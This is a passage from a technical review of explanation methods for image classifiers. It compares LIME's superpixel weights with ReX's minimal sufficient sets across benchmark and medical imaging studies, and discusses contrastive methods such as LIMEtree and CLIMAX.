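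An exact surrogate also shows which superpixels are necessary. In the example with A to E, hiding A from the whole picture lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.37, and hiding B lowers it to 0.47, so each is necessary by itself. But A and C alone score 0.55, so they are sufficient without B. The scores without B differ because E is visible when only B is hidden, but hidden when only A and C are visible. Kelly and Chockler prove that every sufficient set overlaps with every necessary set if the classifier is monotonic, but a single negative weight is enough to break that rule.

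With more than two classes, the label has to score higher than every other class, so the user needs a surrogate for each class and has to compare their totals. The superpixel that helps most against one class may help little against another, so choosing superpixels from a single ranking no longer guarantees the smallest set.

### When the surrogate does not fit

Using the weights to identify sufficient sets can give badly wrong answers when the surrogate is only an approximation. With four superpixels instead of three, every weight is 1/8 both for a detector that needs all four and for one that needs any one of them. For the detector that needs all four, the surrogate's score for the whole picture is 5/16, so with a cut-off of 0.5 a user would wrongly conclude that even the whole picture is not enough. For the detector that needs any one, the surrogate's score for a fully hidden picture is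 11/16, so the user would wrongly conclude that the fill is enough by itself.

A safety margin would help if the user knew the surrogate's largest error. If the error never exceeded 0.1, any set with a total above 0.6 would keep the classifier's score above 0.5. But R² summarises the errors over all the sampled masks, and the error on the mask that keeps only the set in question may be much larger than most.

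A simpler method uses the weights only to choose the order in which superpixels are added, and runs the classifier itself after each addition. Chockler and colleagues extracted sufficient sets this way from the output of every tool they compared, and Kelly and Chockler did the same with LIME's weights. The resulting set is always sufficient for the chosen fill, even if the surrogate is poor, but a bad ranking makes the set larger than necessary.

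### Tests on data about people

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested whether the features that LIME ranks highest are necessary or sufficient. They used three tabular datasets about loans and incomes, so the tests involved no superpixels or fill values. To test necessity, they changed one feature and measured how often this could change the model's decision. To test sufficiency, they fixed that feature and varied the others.

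On the German-Credit data, which has 20 features, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50 per cent, and many values were below 30 per cent. The sufficiency of these features was close to zero, but the test was demanding because one feature had to preserve the decision while the other 19 could change. Mothilal and colleagues also point out that changing the features outside the top three almost always changed the decision, but that test could change 17 features, while the necessity test for a top feature changed only one.

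Features that LIME ranked higher were generally more necessary, but in a hospital model with more than 200 features, changing LIME's third-ranked feature changed the decision more often than changing its first. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) reports similar reversals on data for judging oil and gas prospects, where features that LIME or SHAP (a related method) ranked higher sometimes did not rank higher in necessity or sufficiency.

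Mothilal and colleagues interpret LIME as mainly measuring sufficiency, unlike methods that look for the smallest change that would alter the decision. The mirror-image rule suggests otherwise, because LIME treats sufficiency and necessity exactly alike when all masks have equal weight, and the default settings change this only slightly for a picture with many superpixels.

### What a map of positive weights leaves out

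A map of positive weights doesn't show how many of the highlighted parts the classifier needs, or which of them can replace one another. The map would highlight both the front and rear wheels of a bus whether either wheel alone were enough for the label or the classifier needed both.

LIME's linear surrogate also leaves out interactions between superpixels. In the all-three detector, A and B reinforce each other, while in the any-one detector each makes the other redundant. A surrogate with an extra term for every pair would distinguish the two detectors, because with equal mask weights the term for A and B would be 1/2 for the all-three detector and −1/2 for the any-one detector. But a picture with 60 superpixels has 1,770 pairs, which is more than LIME's default number of masks, and few users could make sense of so many terms.

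The map also omits parts of the image that lower the class score. The user can have LIME mark them, but the map still shows only each superpixel's net effect. If one half of a superpixel raises the score by 0.2 and the other half lowers it by 0.2, the superpixel's weight may be close to zero, and the map marks neither half.

Features that are absent from the picture cannot appear on the map. Ribeiro and colleagues introduce LIME with the example of a model that diagnoses a patient with flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. It can include the missing symptom because the patient's record has an entry for fatigue, but a photograph has no superpixel for missing stripes. If a classifier chooses "horse" over "zebra" because the animal has no stripes, LIME may highlight the plain flank, but the user cannot tell whether the classifier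 responded to the flank's colour, its outline or the lack of stripes.

Some features, such as the sepia tone that Ribeiro and colleagues mention, belong to the whole picture. So does the arrangement of its parts. LIME hides superpixels but never moves them, so its weights cannot show whether a classifier would still recognise a face with the mouth above the eyes.

### What a sufficient set leaves out

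Suppose a detector fires exactly when A is visible. Its only minimal sufficient set is A. But A is also a minimal sufficient set for the any-one detector, so a user who sees only that set cannot tell the two detectors apart. LIME's weights do distinguish them, because A, B and C get weights of 1, 0 and 0 for the first detector and 1/4 each for the any-one detector.

For a monotonic classifier, the full list of minimal sufficient sets would give every necessary set, because the necessary sets are the minimal sets that include at least one member of each sufficient set. The dog detector has two sufficient sets, the head alone and the body with the tail. To make it stop detecting a dog, one has to hide the head and either the body or the tail. With a partial list, a user can easily miss part of what has to be hidden. Image classifiers are not monotonic, so even a full list may give the wrong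 necessary sets.

A sufficient set doesn't show which of its members matter most. For the detector that needs the head together with the body or the tail, the head and body form a sufficient set. The head is in every sufficient set, while the tail could replace the body, but this set doesn't show that difference. ReX ranks pixels in its responsibility map, but the final set doesn't include the ranking.

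A minimal set normally leaves out evidence against the label, because the label is easier to reach without it. In the example with A to E, a user who sees only A and B would not learn that showing E as well would change the label.

A sufficient set also doesn't show which pixels the classifier needs. Bharti, Yi and Sulam compared sufficient and necessary sets on real pictures in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024). Their definitions use the prediction itself instead of the top class. A set is sufficient if the average prediction stays close to the original when the rest of the picture varies. It is necessary if replacing it brings the prediction close to the baseline, which is the average prediction when the whole picture is replaced.

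One of Bharti and colleagues' classifiers predicts whether a celebrity is smiling. The sufficient set covered only the smile. When they removed the smile, kept the rest of the face and had a generative model fill the gap, the model consistently drew another smile, so the classifier's output did not change. The necessary set also included the dimples and eyes. When the generative model replaced the smile, dimples and eyes together, half of the new faces were not smiling. This result depends on using a generative model to fill the gap. A grey patch over the mouth would not have restored the smile, so the mouth alone might have been necessary.

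The sets differed in a more important way for a ResNet18 network that detects haemorrhages in brain scans. In the scans that Bharti and colleagues show, the sufficient set marked one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary set covered at least part of every one. One patient had haemorrhages in both frontal lobes, and the sufficient set included only those on the left. A doctor who saw only that set might think that the network had failed to detect the haemorrhages on the right.

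When they hid all the haemorrhages in that scan, the prediction fell to about 0.64, the same as for the average image they used as fill. If the network reports a haemorrhage whenever the prediction is above 0.5, it would report one even in the average image. Hiding the whole scan would then leave the label unchanged, and a search for a necessary set in Kelly and Chockler's sense might find nothing.

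## Measured comparisons of LIME and minimal sufficient sets

LIME gives every superpixel a weight and ReX returns a small set of pixels, so comparing them requires converting one kind of output into the other. Chockler and colleagues convert every tool's output into a set by applying the last step of ReX's own search to the tool's ranking. They start with a fully hidden picture and restore pixels in order of importance until the classifier again outputs the original top class. The score is the share of the picture restored, and smaller is better.

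LIME normally outputs only weights. All the pixels in a superpixel have the same weight, so when pixels are restored in order of weight, their order within a superpixel is arbitrary. Restoration can therefore end partway through a superpixel, for example with only half of an ear restored.

### Insertion, deletion and outlines

The insertion score is the classifier's average confidence in the class as the same procedure runs until the whole picture is visible. This average equals the area under the curve of confidence against the share of the picture restored, and a higher score is better. The deletion score is the average confidence as pixels are removed from the whole picture in the same order, so a lower score is better.

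Chockler and colleagues divide both scores by the confidence for the whole picture, so an insertion score can exceed 1. Suppose the confidence is 0 with no pixels visible, 0.6 with a quarter of them, 0.7 with half, 0.6 with three quarters and 0.5 with all of them. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.54, and dividing by 0.5 gives a score of 1.08. The confidence falls after the halfway point because the lowest-ranked pixels count against the class.

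When people have outlined the object in an image, another measure is the share of the set's pixels that fall inside the outline. This measure ignores how much of the object the set covers, so a set of one pixel on a dog's nose would get a perfect score.

### Results on photographs

Chockler and colleagues ran ReX and eight other tools on four image collections, using three networks. Two of the collections, VOC2012 and ECSSD, come with object outlines. The third contains ImageNet photographs, and the fourth contains ImageNet photographs with black patches placed so that the top class stayed the same. Each cell of the table gives the figure for LIME first, then the figure for ReX.

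| Network and pictures | Area needed | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Share inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 6.5% / 3.3% | 0.99 / 1.11 | 0.33 / 0.34 | no outlines |
| ResNet50, VOC | 11.2% / 4.3% | 0.96 / 1.22 | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.30 / 0.64 |
| ResNet50, ECSSD | 10.1% / 4.2% | 1.00 / 1.22 | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.65 / 0.62 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 22.5% / 16.9% | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.20 | no outlines |
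| ViT, VOC | 27.7% / 22.1% | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.26 / 0.55 |
| ViT, ECSSD | 27.0% / 20.1% | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.12 / 0.15 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| ConvNext, ImageNet | 4.9% / 2.9% | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.47 / 0.35 | no outlines |
| ConvNext, VOC | 6.9% / 3.6% | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.30 / 0.63 |
| ConvNext, ECSSD | 8.5% / 3.6% | 0.72 / 0.90 | 0.32 / 0.21 | 0.58 / 0.57 |

ReX needed less of the picture than LIME in every row, and also on the pictures with black patches. On ImageNet with ResNet50, its sets average about 1,670 pixels and LIME's about 3,260, or about two and four superpixels in a picture divided into 60. These averages probably overstate the difference for a typical picture. The standard deviation of LIME's set sizes in that row is 9.7 per cent of the picture, against 3.5 per cent for ReX, so a minority of very large sets raises LIME's average. ReX still had the lowest median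 of all the tools with each network.

The choice of network affected the averages more than the choice of tool did. Switching from ResNet50 to ViT raised LIME's average on ImageNet by 16 percentage points and ReX's by 14.

LIME scored better than ReX on insertion in five of the twelve comparisons, which were all four collections with ViT and the pictures with black patches with ConvNext. LIME never led by more than 0.05, while ReX led by 0.26 on VOC with ResNet50. Chockler and colleagues conclude that ReX's results are superior on standard measures, but with ViT this is true of area and not of insertion.

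The results for the outlines are also mixed. On ECSSD, a slightly larger share of LIME's sets than of ReX's lay inside the outline with all three networks. But LIME's sets are larger, so they still contain more pixels outside it. With ResNet50, those pixels cover roughly 3.5 per cent of the picture for LIME and 1.6 per cent for ReX.

On VOC, ReX's share is more than twice LIME's, but this gap is harder to interpret. With ResNet50, ReX's share is about the same on VOC as on ECSSD, while the shares of all eight other tools are lower on VOC, most of them by about half. VOC pictures often contain several objects, which might explain why the other tools' shares are lower but not why ReX's isn't. Chockler and colleagues do not explain this, and until someone does, the gap on VOC is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

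The black patches test whether a tool picks pixels that have nothing to do with the object. With ResNet50, 97 per cent of the average ReX set lay outside the patch, compared with 89 per cent for LIME. KernelShap, which uses the same framework as LIME, can serve as a baseline for chance because its insertion and deletion scores are almost equal, as they would be for a random ranking. Its figure was 92 per cent, so LIME's sets avoided the patches no better than chance.

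### The case for area and against deletion

Chockler and colleagues favour area as a measure because they define an explanation as a minimal sufficient set, so any pixel beyond the minimum is superfluous. This argument depends entirely on their definition, because a user who wants to see everything that raised the score has no reason to prefer fewer pixels.

They reject deletion because it assumes that a picture has only one sufficient set. Their photograph of a starfish has four, and ReX's map of it gets a good insertion score of 0.97 but a deletion score of 0.32, which is poor by the usual reading. A photograph of a bison with a single important region gets a deletion score of 0.1. Confidence in "starfish" stays high for longer because pixels from all four sets have to be removed, so the score can be poor even if the ranking of pixels is accurate. Results for other tools also suggest that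 deletion is a poor guide to sufficiency. GradientShap, a gradient-based tool, has the lowest (best) deletion score on VOC with ResNet50, at 0.07, yet it needs 39 per cent of the picture to recover the class.

However, the starfish and the bison only show that deletion scores for different pictures are not comparable. Two rankings of the same starfish can be compared because the four sufficient sets are the same for both, and the ranking that disrupts all four sooner is better at locating the pixels necessary for the classification. Insertion rewards a ranking that starts with a sufficient set, while deletion rewards one that starts with a necessary set, so anyone interested in both kinds of set needs both scores. Dropping deletion would hardly affect how LIME compares with ReX anyway, since ReX has the lower deletion score in seven of the twelve comparisons.

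### Whether small area is a fair target

ReX's makers designed and ran this comparison, which checks whether a small set of pixels keeps the top class. ReX ranks pixels by searching for small combinations of rectangles that do this, so the test matches what ReX looks for. LIME ranks superpixels by their average effect on the confidence, and the superpixels with the largest average effects may not be enough together to keep that class.

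Suppose a classifier gives the label when A and B are both visible, or when C is visible with D or E. With equal mask weights, C has a LIME weight of 9/16, A and B have 5/16 each, and D and E have 3/16 each. These weights are correct as averages, but restoring the superpixels from highest weight to lowest brings the label back only after C, A and B, although A and B would have been enough. Exact responsibility scores would be no better here, because each of the five superpixels belongs to a sufficient pair, so they all score 1/2.

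Checking afterwards whether the label stays the same without each superpixel would remove C. Adding this step to the test would show how much of LIME's extra area a user could drop.

The rest of the difference may come from resolution, because LIME cannot rank the pixels within a superpixel. This is a limitation of LIME, so it does not make the test unfair.

### What default settings meant for LIME

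Chockler and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings in Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch. They do not state which segmentation or how many masks they used. As of October 2025, Captum's defaults differ greatly from those of the LIME software that Garreau and Mardaoui describe.

| Setting | LIME software | Captum |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | quickshift | none unless the user supplies one |
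| Masks | about 1,000 | 25 (50 according to the help text) |
| Fill value | mean colour of the superpixel | zero |
| Regression | ridge | lasso |
| Kernel width | 0.25 | 1 |

Without a segmentation, Captum treats every colour value of every pixel as a separate feature. LIME would then have to estimate 150,528 weights from 25 masks, and the lasso would set nearly all of them to zero, leaving a ranking close to random. KernelShap may well have run without a segmentation, because its ranking in this study was close to random and it needed 67 per cent of the average ImageNet picture with ResNet50. LIME needed only 6.5 per cent, so Chockler and colleagues almost certainly gave it superpixels. They also write that LIME works best with them. Their description does not show whether the superpixels were good.

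The number of masks matters just as much. With 60 superpixels and 25 masks, LIME has to estimate more than twice as many weights as it has measurements. Captum's lasso also sets weights below about 0.04 to exactly zero. After restoring the superpixels with positive weights, the procedure restores the many tied at zero in arbitrary order, which could produce the occasional very large sets that raise LIME's average. ReX uses far more masked pictures, averaging about 2,000 per explanation according to *MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023).

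Chockler and colleagues may have raised the number of masks without mentioning it. LIME took about four seconds per picture, as long as ReX. That would be slow for 25 runs of the classifier, but the gradient methods, which need few runs, took about three seconds, so the timing doesn't show whether the number was raised. A convincing comparison would give LIME and ReX the same number of classifier runs and try LIME with several segmentations.

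### Almost equal when the confidence has to match

Kelly and Chockler used the pixel rankings from LIME and ReX to build both sufficient and complete sets. They ran both tools and Grad-CAM, a white-box method, on images from ImageNet, VOC and ECSSD, with ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t, a vision transformer, as the classifiers. Sufficient sets averaged 7,037 pixels for LIME, about 14 per cent of the picture, and 2,173 for ReX, about 4 per cent. Kelly and Chockler describe LIME and ReX as performing similarly, although LIME's sufficient sets are more than three times the size of ReX's.

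The difference almost vanished when a complete set had to give the classifier the same confidence as the whole picture. ReX then needed 53 per cent of the picture, LIME 54 per cent and Grad-CAM 59 per cent.

A small part of the picture may be enough to determine the class, while much of the rest affects the exact confidence. That would fit the washbasin photograph, where matching the confidence took 82 per cent of the picture. If so, ReX has an advantage in finding a small sufficient set, but little in finding everything that influences the score.

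But the program's stopping rule may also have produced the near-tie. The program stops as soon as the confidence matches the original, and a fluctuating confidence might reach that value almost anywhere. If every stopping point were equally likely, the sets would average 50 per cent of the picture, with a standard deviation of 29 per cent. The standard deviations in the experiment were 28 per cent for ReX, 30 per cent for LIME and 31 per cent for Grad-CAM. This resemblance suggests that the final size is a poor measure of the ranking's quality, though it doesn't prove that the program stops at random. The Grad-CAM results also suggest this. Grad-CAM needed 61 per cent of the picture for a sufficient set with Swin_t and only 5 per cent with ResNet50, yet its average for matching the confidence was close to those of ReX and LIME.

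The tools may also have chosen different pixels, even though their sets are about the same size. Two unrelated sets covering 53 and 54 per cent of a picture would overlap on about 29 per cent of it by chance. The sets are also not minimal, so the classifier may need less than half the picture to reach its original confidence.

### Tumours in brain scans and mammograms

Medical images are a harder test for LIME because the important region is often small and the tissue around it looks similar. Blake and colleagues (2023) compared five tools on a network that detects brain tumours. They used 1,252 MRI slices in which the network had correctly reported a tumour and a radiologist had outlined it. They kept each tool's default settings, except that they set the number of masked scans to 2,000 where the tool allowed it.

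| Tool | Overlap with the radiologist's outline (Dice) | Separate areas in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 9.1 |
| SHAP | 0.27 | 12.0 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| RISE | 0.10 | 2.6 |

RISE, another black-box method, averages the results of many random masks without using superpixels. Unlike the share inside the outline, the Dice coefficient penalises a set that covers too little of the tumour as well as one that covers too much.

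Blake and colleagues attribute LIME's low score to its segments and its fill value. Each scan had about 40 segments, which were generally too large for the anatomy and did not correspond to it. Five segments would cover an eighth of the scan. If a tumour covers 3 per cent, an explanation that size cannot have a Dice coefficient above 0.39, even if it contains the whole tumour. The mean-colour fill also changes such uniform images little, so the masked scans were too alike to give LIME much information. Occasionally a segment followed the edge of an irregular tumour, and LIME then traced part of the tumour's shape better than the other tools did.

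Some of ReX's explanations had a straight edge that cut through the tumour, because the search stopped as soon as a square box contained enough of the tumour to keep the label. A sufficient set needs only that much, but leaving out the rest lowers the overlap with the tumour's outline. A doctor who took such a set for the full extent of the tumour would underestimate its size.

This comparison also comes from ReX's makers, and it assumes that a good explanation matches what a radiologist would mark. That assumption is open to some doubt because the network sometimes treated eyeballs as signs of cancer. An accurate explanation of those decisions would have to mark the eyeballs, which would lower its score.

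A 2022 mammogram study from outside the ReX group gives some support to the finding about LIME. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan compared LIME, RISE and SHAP on a network that separates benign from malignant tumours. They chose quickshift settings that gave many small segments, which dealt with one of the problems in the brain scans. Two radiologists scored the explanations of ten mammograms from 0 to 3 for agreement with their own opinion. Neither gave any explanation a 3, and LIME appeared to do worst, though ten mammograms are too few to rank the tools reliably. Across 56 test pictures, any two of the tools shared on average only 20 to 30 per cent of their most important pixels, so at least some of the disagreement with the radiologists must come from the tools and not from the network.

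### LIME's top superpixels shown alone

*Evaluating Explanations of Convolutional Neural Network Image Classifications* (Shah and Sheppard, 2020) independently tested whether the area LIME highlights is sufficient, but did not compare LIME with another method. Shah and Sheppard trained Inception-v3 networks on photographs of cats and dogs and of five kinds of flower. They ran LIME with quickshift and 1,000 masks, kept the 1 to 25 superpixels with the highest positive weights, hid everything else and ran the network again. Twenty-five superpixels covered about half the picture.

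The network classified every complete test picture of a cat or dog correctly. With a single superpixel visible, it still recognised 85 per cent of the cats, rising to 95 per cent with 25. It did much worse on dogs with few superpixels and reached 90 per cent only with 25. Shah and Sheppard suggest that dogs vary more in appearance and so need a more complex explanation. A simpler possibility is that the network outputs "cat" when almost all of the picture is hidden. The fill alone would then be nearly sufficient for "cat", and the 85 per cent would be poor evidence of what the superpixels contribute. Running the network on a completely hidden picture would distinguish between these explanations.

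The flower results varied even more. With 25 superpixels, the network recognised 84 per cent of daisies, against 97 per cent with the complete pictures, but only 29 per cent of dandelions, against 67 per cent. It recognised more roses and sunflowers with 25 superpixels than with the complete pictures, which Shah and Sheppard take as a sign that LIME had filtered out noise. But they had used LIME to explain the correct class even when the network had chosen another one. For a rose that the network had called a daisy, LIME picked out the superpixels that favoured "rose", so hiding the rest could easily correct the mistake.

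As in the tests by Knab and colleagues, LIME's top superpixels were often sufficient, but a user must run the classifier on them to be sure.

Shah and Sheppard also found that superpixels can carry information about a class without being sufficient for a particular network to recognise it. They trained new networks only on pictures reduced to their top five superpixels, and these networks reached an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 90 per cent on complete photographs of both cats and dogs. The original network had often failed to recognise dogs from the same five superpixels, possibly because it had never seen pictures with most of their content hidden.

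## Explanations for classes the model did not choose

A classifier gives a probability for every class each time it runs, so LIME can explain the other classes with the same masked pictures it uses to explain the top class. Running the network is the slow part. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network. A map for each additional class needs only another regression on the same results.

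### Three maps of a dog with a guitar

In the photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar, Inception's top class was "electric guitar" at 0.32, ahead of "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. Ribeiro and colleagues made a LIME map for each of these classes. They conclude from the "electric guitar" map that the network mistook the acoustic guitar for an electric one because of the fretboard. In their view, this should increase a user's trust in the network because the mistake is reasonable.

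The map for "Labrador" marks the dog, which helps explain the low confidence of 0.32 for "electric guitar". There was little uncertainty in the network's output about whether the image contained a guitar, since the two guitar classes add up to 0.56 and much of the remaining probability went to a second object. The map for "electric guitar" alone would not have shown this.

The maps are less helpful for explaining why the network chose the wrong guitar. Acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so the fretboard's positive weight for "electric guitar" explains the mistake only if its weight for "acoustic guitar" is smaller. The maps don't show these weights. Each map shows why a class got some probability at all, but comparing two maps doesn't explain why one class got more than the other.

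### Why this class rather than that one

The philosopher Peter Lipton discussed this kind of question in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). When he asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor, the boy answered that he was full. That explains why he threw the food rather than eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he threw it rather than leaving it on his plate. According to Lipton, to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second. Being full is as much a reason to leave the food as to throw it, so it doesn't explain the choice between them.

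Tim Miller brought this idea to AI in a 2019 survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, in which he argues that people usually have an alternative in mind when they ask why, even if they don't mention it. One of his examples is a program that labels a picture "spider". If someone asks why it didn't choose "beetle", a good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The same answer wouldn't help someone who had expected "scorpion", because scorpions also have eight legs.

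*LIMETREE* (Sokol and Flach, 2025) distinguishes the question "why A rather than B?" from "why A, as opposed to anything else?" LIME addresses the second question, because its surrogate for A treats all the other classes as one. If the probability of A is below 0.5, the surrogate cannot show whether another class is more probable than A or whether many classes with low probabilities share the rest.

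### Subtracting one class's weights from another's

LIME can answer the first question with a subtraction. Nanavati and Prasad (2023), in *CLIMAX*, write out the solution of LIME's ridge regression, which in simplified notation is

w = (ZᵀΠZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀΠy

Z contains the masks, one per row, Π contains their proximity weights, λ is the strength of the ridge penalty, I is the identity matrix, and y lists the classifier's scores for one class. Only y differs between classes. The rest of the formula is a fixed matrix that multiplies y, so

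w(y_A) − w(y_B) = w(y_A − y_B)

Because LIME's weights are linear in the score being explained, subtracting the weights for class B from those for class A gives exactly the weights LIME would assign when explaining the difference between the two scores.

The table applies this to the guitar picture, with invented weights that reproduce the network's actual probabilities.

| Superpixel | Weight for "electric guitar" | Weight for "acoustic guitar" | Difference |
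|---|---|---|---|
| Fretboard | 0.20 | 0.08 | +0.12 |
| Body of the guitar | 0.07 | 0.15 | −0.08 |
| Dog | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Background | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Intercept | 0.09 | 0.04 | +0.05 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.08 |

The body of the guitar is positively relevant to both classes, so LIME may highlight it on both maps. But it raises "acoustic guitar" by more, so it counts against the predicted class, "electric guitar". Hiding the body would lower "electric guitar" to 0.25 and "acoustic guitar" to 0.09, doubling the lead of "electric guitar" from 0.08 to 0.16. Hiding the fretboard would put "acoustic guitar" ahead, at 0.16 against 0.12. With these weights, Ribeiro and colleagues' reading of the picture would be right, but readers need the last column to see that.

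The subtraction is exact only if both fits use the same masks, proximity weights and superpixels. The K-LASSO procedure in the 2016 paper chooses ten superpixels separately for each class, so the published guitar maps may come from fits with different superpixels. If the two sets of weights come from separate runs, the difference also contains random error from both. With a standard error of 0.013 for each weight, the difference has a standard error of about 0.018, and the dog's −0.01 could not be distinguished from zero.

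### Why logits and probabilities give different answers

The score in y can be a probability or a logit, and the choice affects comparisons between two classes. For any single picture, the class with the higher logit also has the higher probability, but the size of the gap can change between pictures on one scale and stay the same on the other.

Suppose hiding the dog removes all the evidence for "Labrador" and leaves every other logit unchanged. The 0.21 probability of "Labrador" is then divided among the remaining classes in proportion to their probabilities.

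| Picture | Electric guitar | Acoustic guitar | Difference in probability | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.320 | 0.240 | 0.080 | 0.29 |
| Dog hidden | 0.405 | 0.304 | 0.101 | 0.29 |

On the probability scale, the dog seems to count towards the acoustic guitar, because the gap between the two guitars widens without it. On the logit scale, the dog has no effect on the choice between the guitars, which is surely the better description. Softmax makes the probability of each class depend on all the others, so a third class can change the difference between two classes' probabilities even though it cannot change the difference between their logits.

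Logits have a drawback too. Suppose a masked picture shows only a scrap of fretboard, and the network gives "bath towel" 0.95, "electric guitar" 0.004 and "acoustic guitar" 0.0005. The two guitar probabilities differ by only 0.0035, but their logits differ by about 2.1, seven times as much as for the whole photograph. Such pictures strongly influence a regression on logits, even though both guitar classes are very unlikely in them. LIME's default masks hide about half of the picture, so such cases may be common.

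A user without access to the logits can calculate the difference between two classes' logits, because it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This works as long as the classifier doesn't round small probabilities to zero. Logits are usually the better scale for the choice between two classes. If the two scales disagree about the sign of a superpixel's weight, the user may want to check whether a third class is involved.

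### LIMEtree: one tree for several classes

A difference between weights is still an average over many masks and does not capture interactions between superpixels. *LIMEtree* (2020) replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a decision tree. Each split in the tree tests whether one superpixel is visible, and each leaf gives an estimated probability for every class the user wants to compare. All these classes share the same tree and therefore the same splits.

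The program grows the tree one branch at a time until the error falls below a limit the user sets. To calculate this error, it sums the squared errors across all classes for each mask, halves the sum, and then averages the results using the proximity weights. The largest possible sum is 2, which occurs when the classifier gives one class a probability of 1 and the tree gives a different class a probability of 1, so halving keeps the error between 0 and 1.

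Sokol and Flach demonstrate the method on a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, divided into eight segments. The network assigns 99.28 per cent to "tennis ball", 0.67 per cent to "golden retriever" and 0.04 per cent to "Labrador retriever". LIME's maps for the two breeds are hard to tell apart because in both the ball has a large negative weight and the dog's face a large positive one. Eight segments give only 256 masks, so the program can run the network on all of them and look up the answer to almost any question. The table shows some results with masked segments filled in black.

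| Hidden segments | Top class |
|---|---|
| None | tennis ball (99%) |
| 8 (the ball) | golden retriever (97%) |
| 1, 2, 7 and 8 | Labrador retriever (98%) |
| 2, 3 and 7 | golden retriever (54%) |
| 1 and 8 | tennis ball |
| All except 7 and 8 | tennis ball (97%) |

Comparing the second and third rows helps explain why the network chooses "golden retriever" over "Labrador retriever". With the ball hidden, the network gives "golden retriever" a probability close to 1. When segments 1, 2 and 7 are hidden as well, it gives "Labrador retriever" a probability close to 1. The network therefore uses something in those three segments to distinguish the breeds. Sokol and Flach suggest that segment 1 may show the long coat.

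Other rows are harder to explain. Hiding segments 2, 3 and 7 gives "golden retriever" even though the ball is visible and the dog's face (segment 3) is hidden. Hiding the ball together with segment 1 gives "tennis ball" again. Neighbouring segments probably contain some of the ball's pixels, including part of its white stripe, which may be enough for the network to predict "tennis ball" when less of the dog is visible. The black patches may also affect the prediction. A linear surrogate would average over these cases, so the user would not learn about them.

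A tree small enough to read also averages the network's outputs over many masks. Sokol and Flach show one with only two levels, which splits first on whether the ball is hidden and, if it is, on whether the dog's face is hidden. When the ball is hidden and the face is visible, the tree gives the two breeds almost equal probabilities. But that leaf covers 64 masks, including the one that hides only the ball, for which the network gives "golden retriever" a probability of 97 per cent.

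A second version of LIMEtree deals with this by finding the mask in each leaf that hides the fewest segments and replacing the leaf's numbers with the network's own probabilities for that mask. The tree then matches the network exactly for those masks, but is often less accurate for the others in the same leaf. A third version gives every mask its own leaf, so the tree always matches the network, but it is then just a list of the network's outputs. With 60 superpixels, the list would have more than a billion billion entries, so LIMEtree depends on dividing the picture into a few meaningful segments.

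Sokol and Flach compared the trees with LIME on ImageNet photographs and two collections of small pictures. The ordinary tree imitated the networks more closely than LIME at two thirds of LIME's complexity, and the version with corrected leaves did so at three quarters. However, they measure a tree's complexity by its depth as a share of the number of segments, which understates the tree's size. With nine segments, a tree at two thirds of full depth has six levels and up to 64 leaves, so it needs up to 192 probabilities for three classes, while LIME needs 30 numbers. Users don't have to read the whole tree, though, because a program can extract the answer to a particular question, such as the smallest change that switches the prediction from "tennis ball" to "golden retriever".

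### CLIMAX: fitting the boundary between classes

Nanavati and Prasad object to LIME's use of linear regression to explain a classifier, because the regression may give weights for a class even if the classifier hardly ever ranks that class first for the samples. Their method, CLIMAX, instead fits a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a sample falls on one side of a boundary.

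One version keeps LIME's weighted ridge regression but replaces each probability p with its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). This gives more importance to changes near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 increases the log-odds by 0.41, while a rise from 0.01 to 0.11 increases them by 2.50. The other version fits the logistic model directly by minimising the cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for probabilities, and leaves out the proximity weights.

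Both versions need samples from each side of the boundary. CLIMAX draws samples further and further from the original until every class is represented, then adds more from the rare classes. It can either repeat existing samples, which adds no information, or fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the samples and draw new ones from it. An optional last step keeps only the samples that most influence the fit.

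In tests on four tables of medical and radar data, Nanavati and Prasad explained ten cases 20 times each with varying numbers of samples. The cross-entropy version of CLIMAX with newly drawn samples chose the same top five features more consistently than LIME and two methods designed to make LIME more stable. Their only image examples are handwritten digits. CLIMAX marks the upper half of a 3 as evidence for "3" and treats the lower half as neutral, which makes sense because a 5 has much the same lower half. They report no measurements of how often this happens.

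CLIMAX is also less contrastive than its name suggests. The log-odds compare a class with all the others together, so with ten digits the method explains why the network chose "3" rather than the other nine digits as a group. It compares a class with a particular alternative only when there are two classes. In that case, LIME's weights for one class are already the weights for the other with the signs reversed, if the fit includes an intercept. CLIMAX therefore adds only a different scale and a better balance of samples.

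### Contrasts inside the network

A user with access to the network's internals can look for contrasts without masks. The gradient of the difference between two logits shows which small changes to the picture would help one class more than the other. As with LIME weights, it equals the difference between the two separate gradients, so evidence that helps both classes equally cancels out. Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues took this approach in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020). They adapted Grad-CAM to send a measure of the contrast between two classes back through the network, instead of the score of one class.

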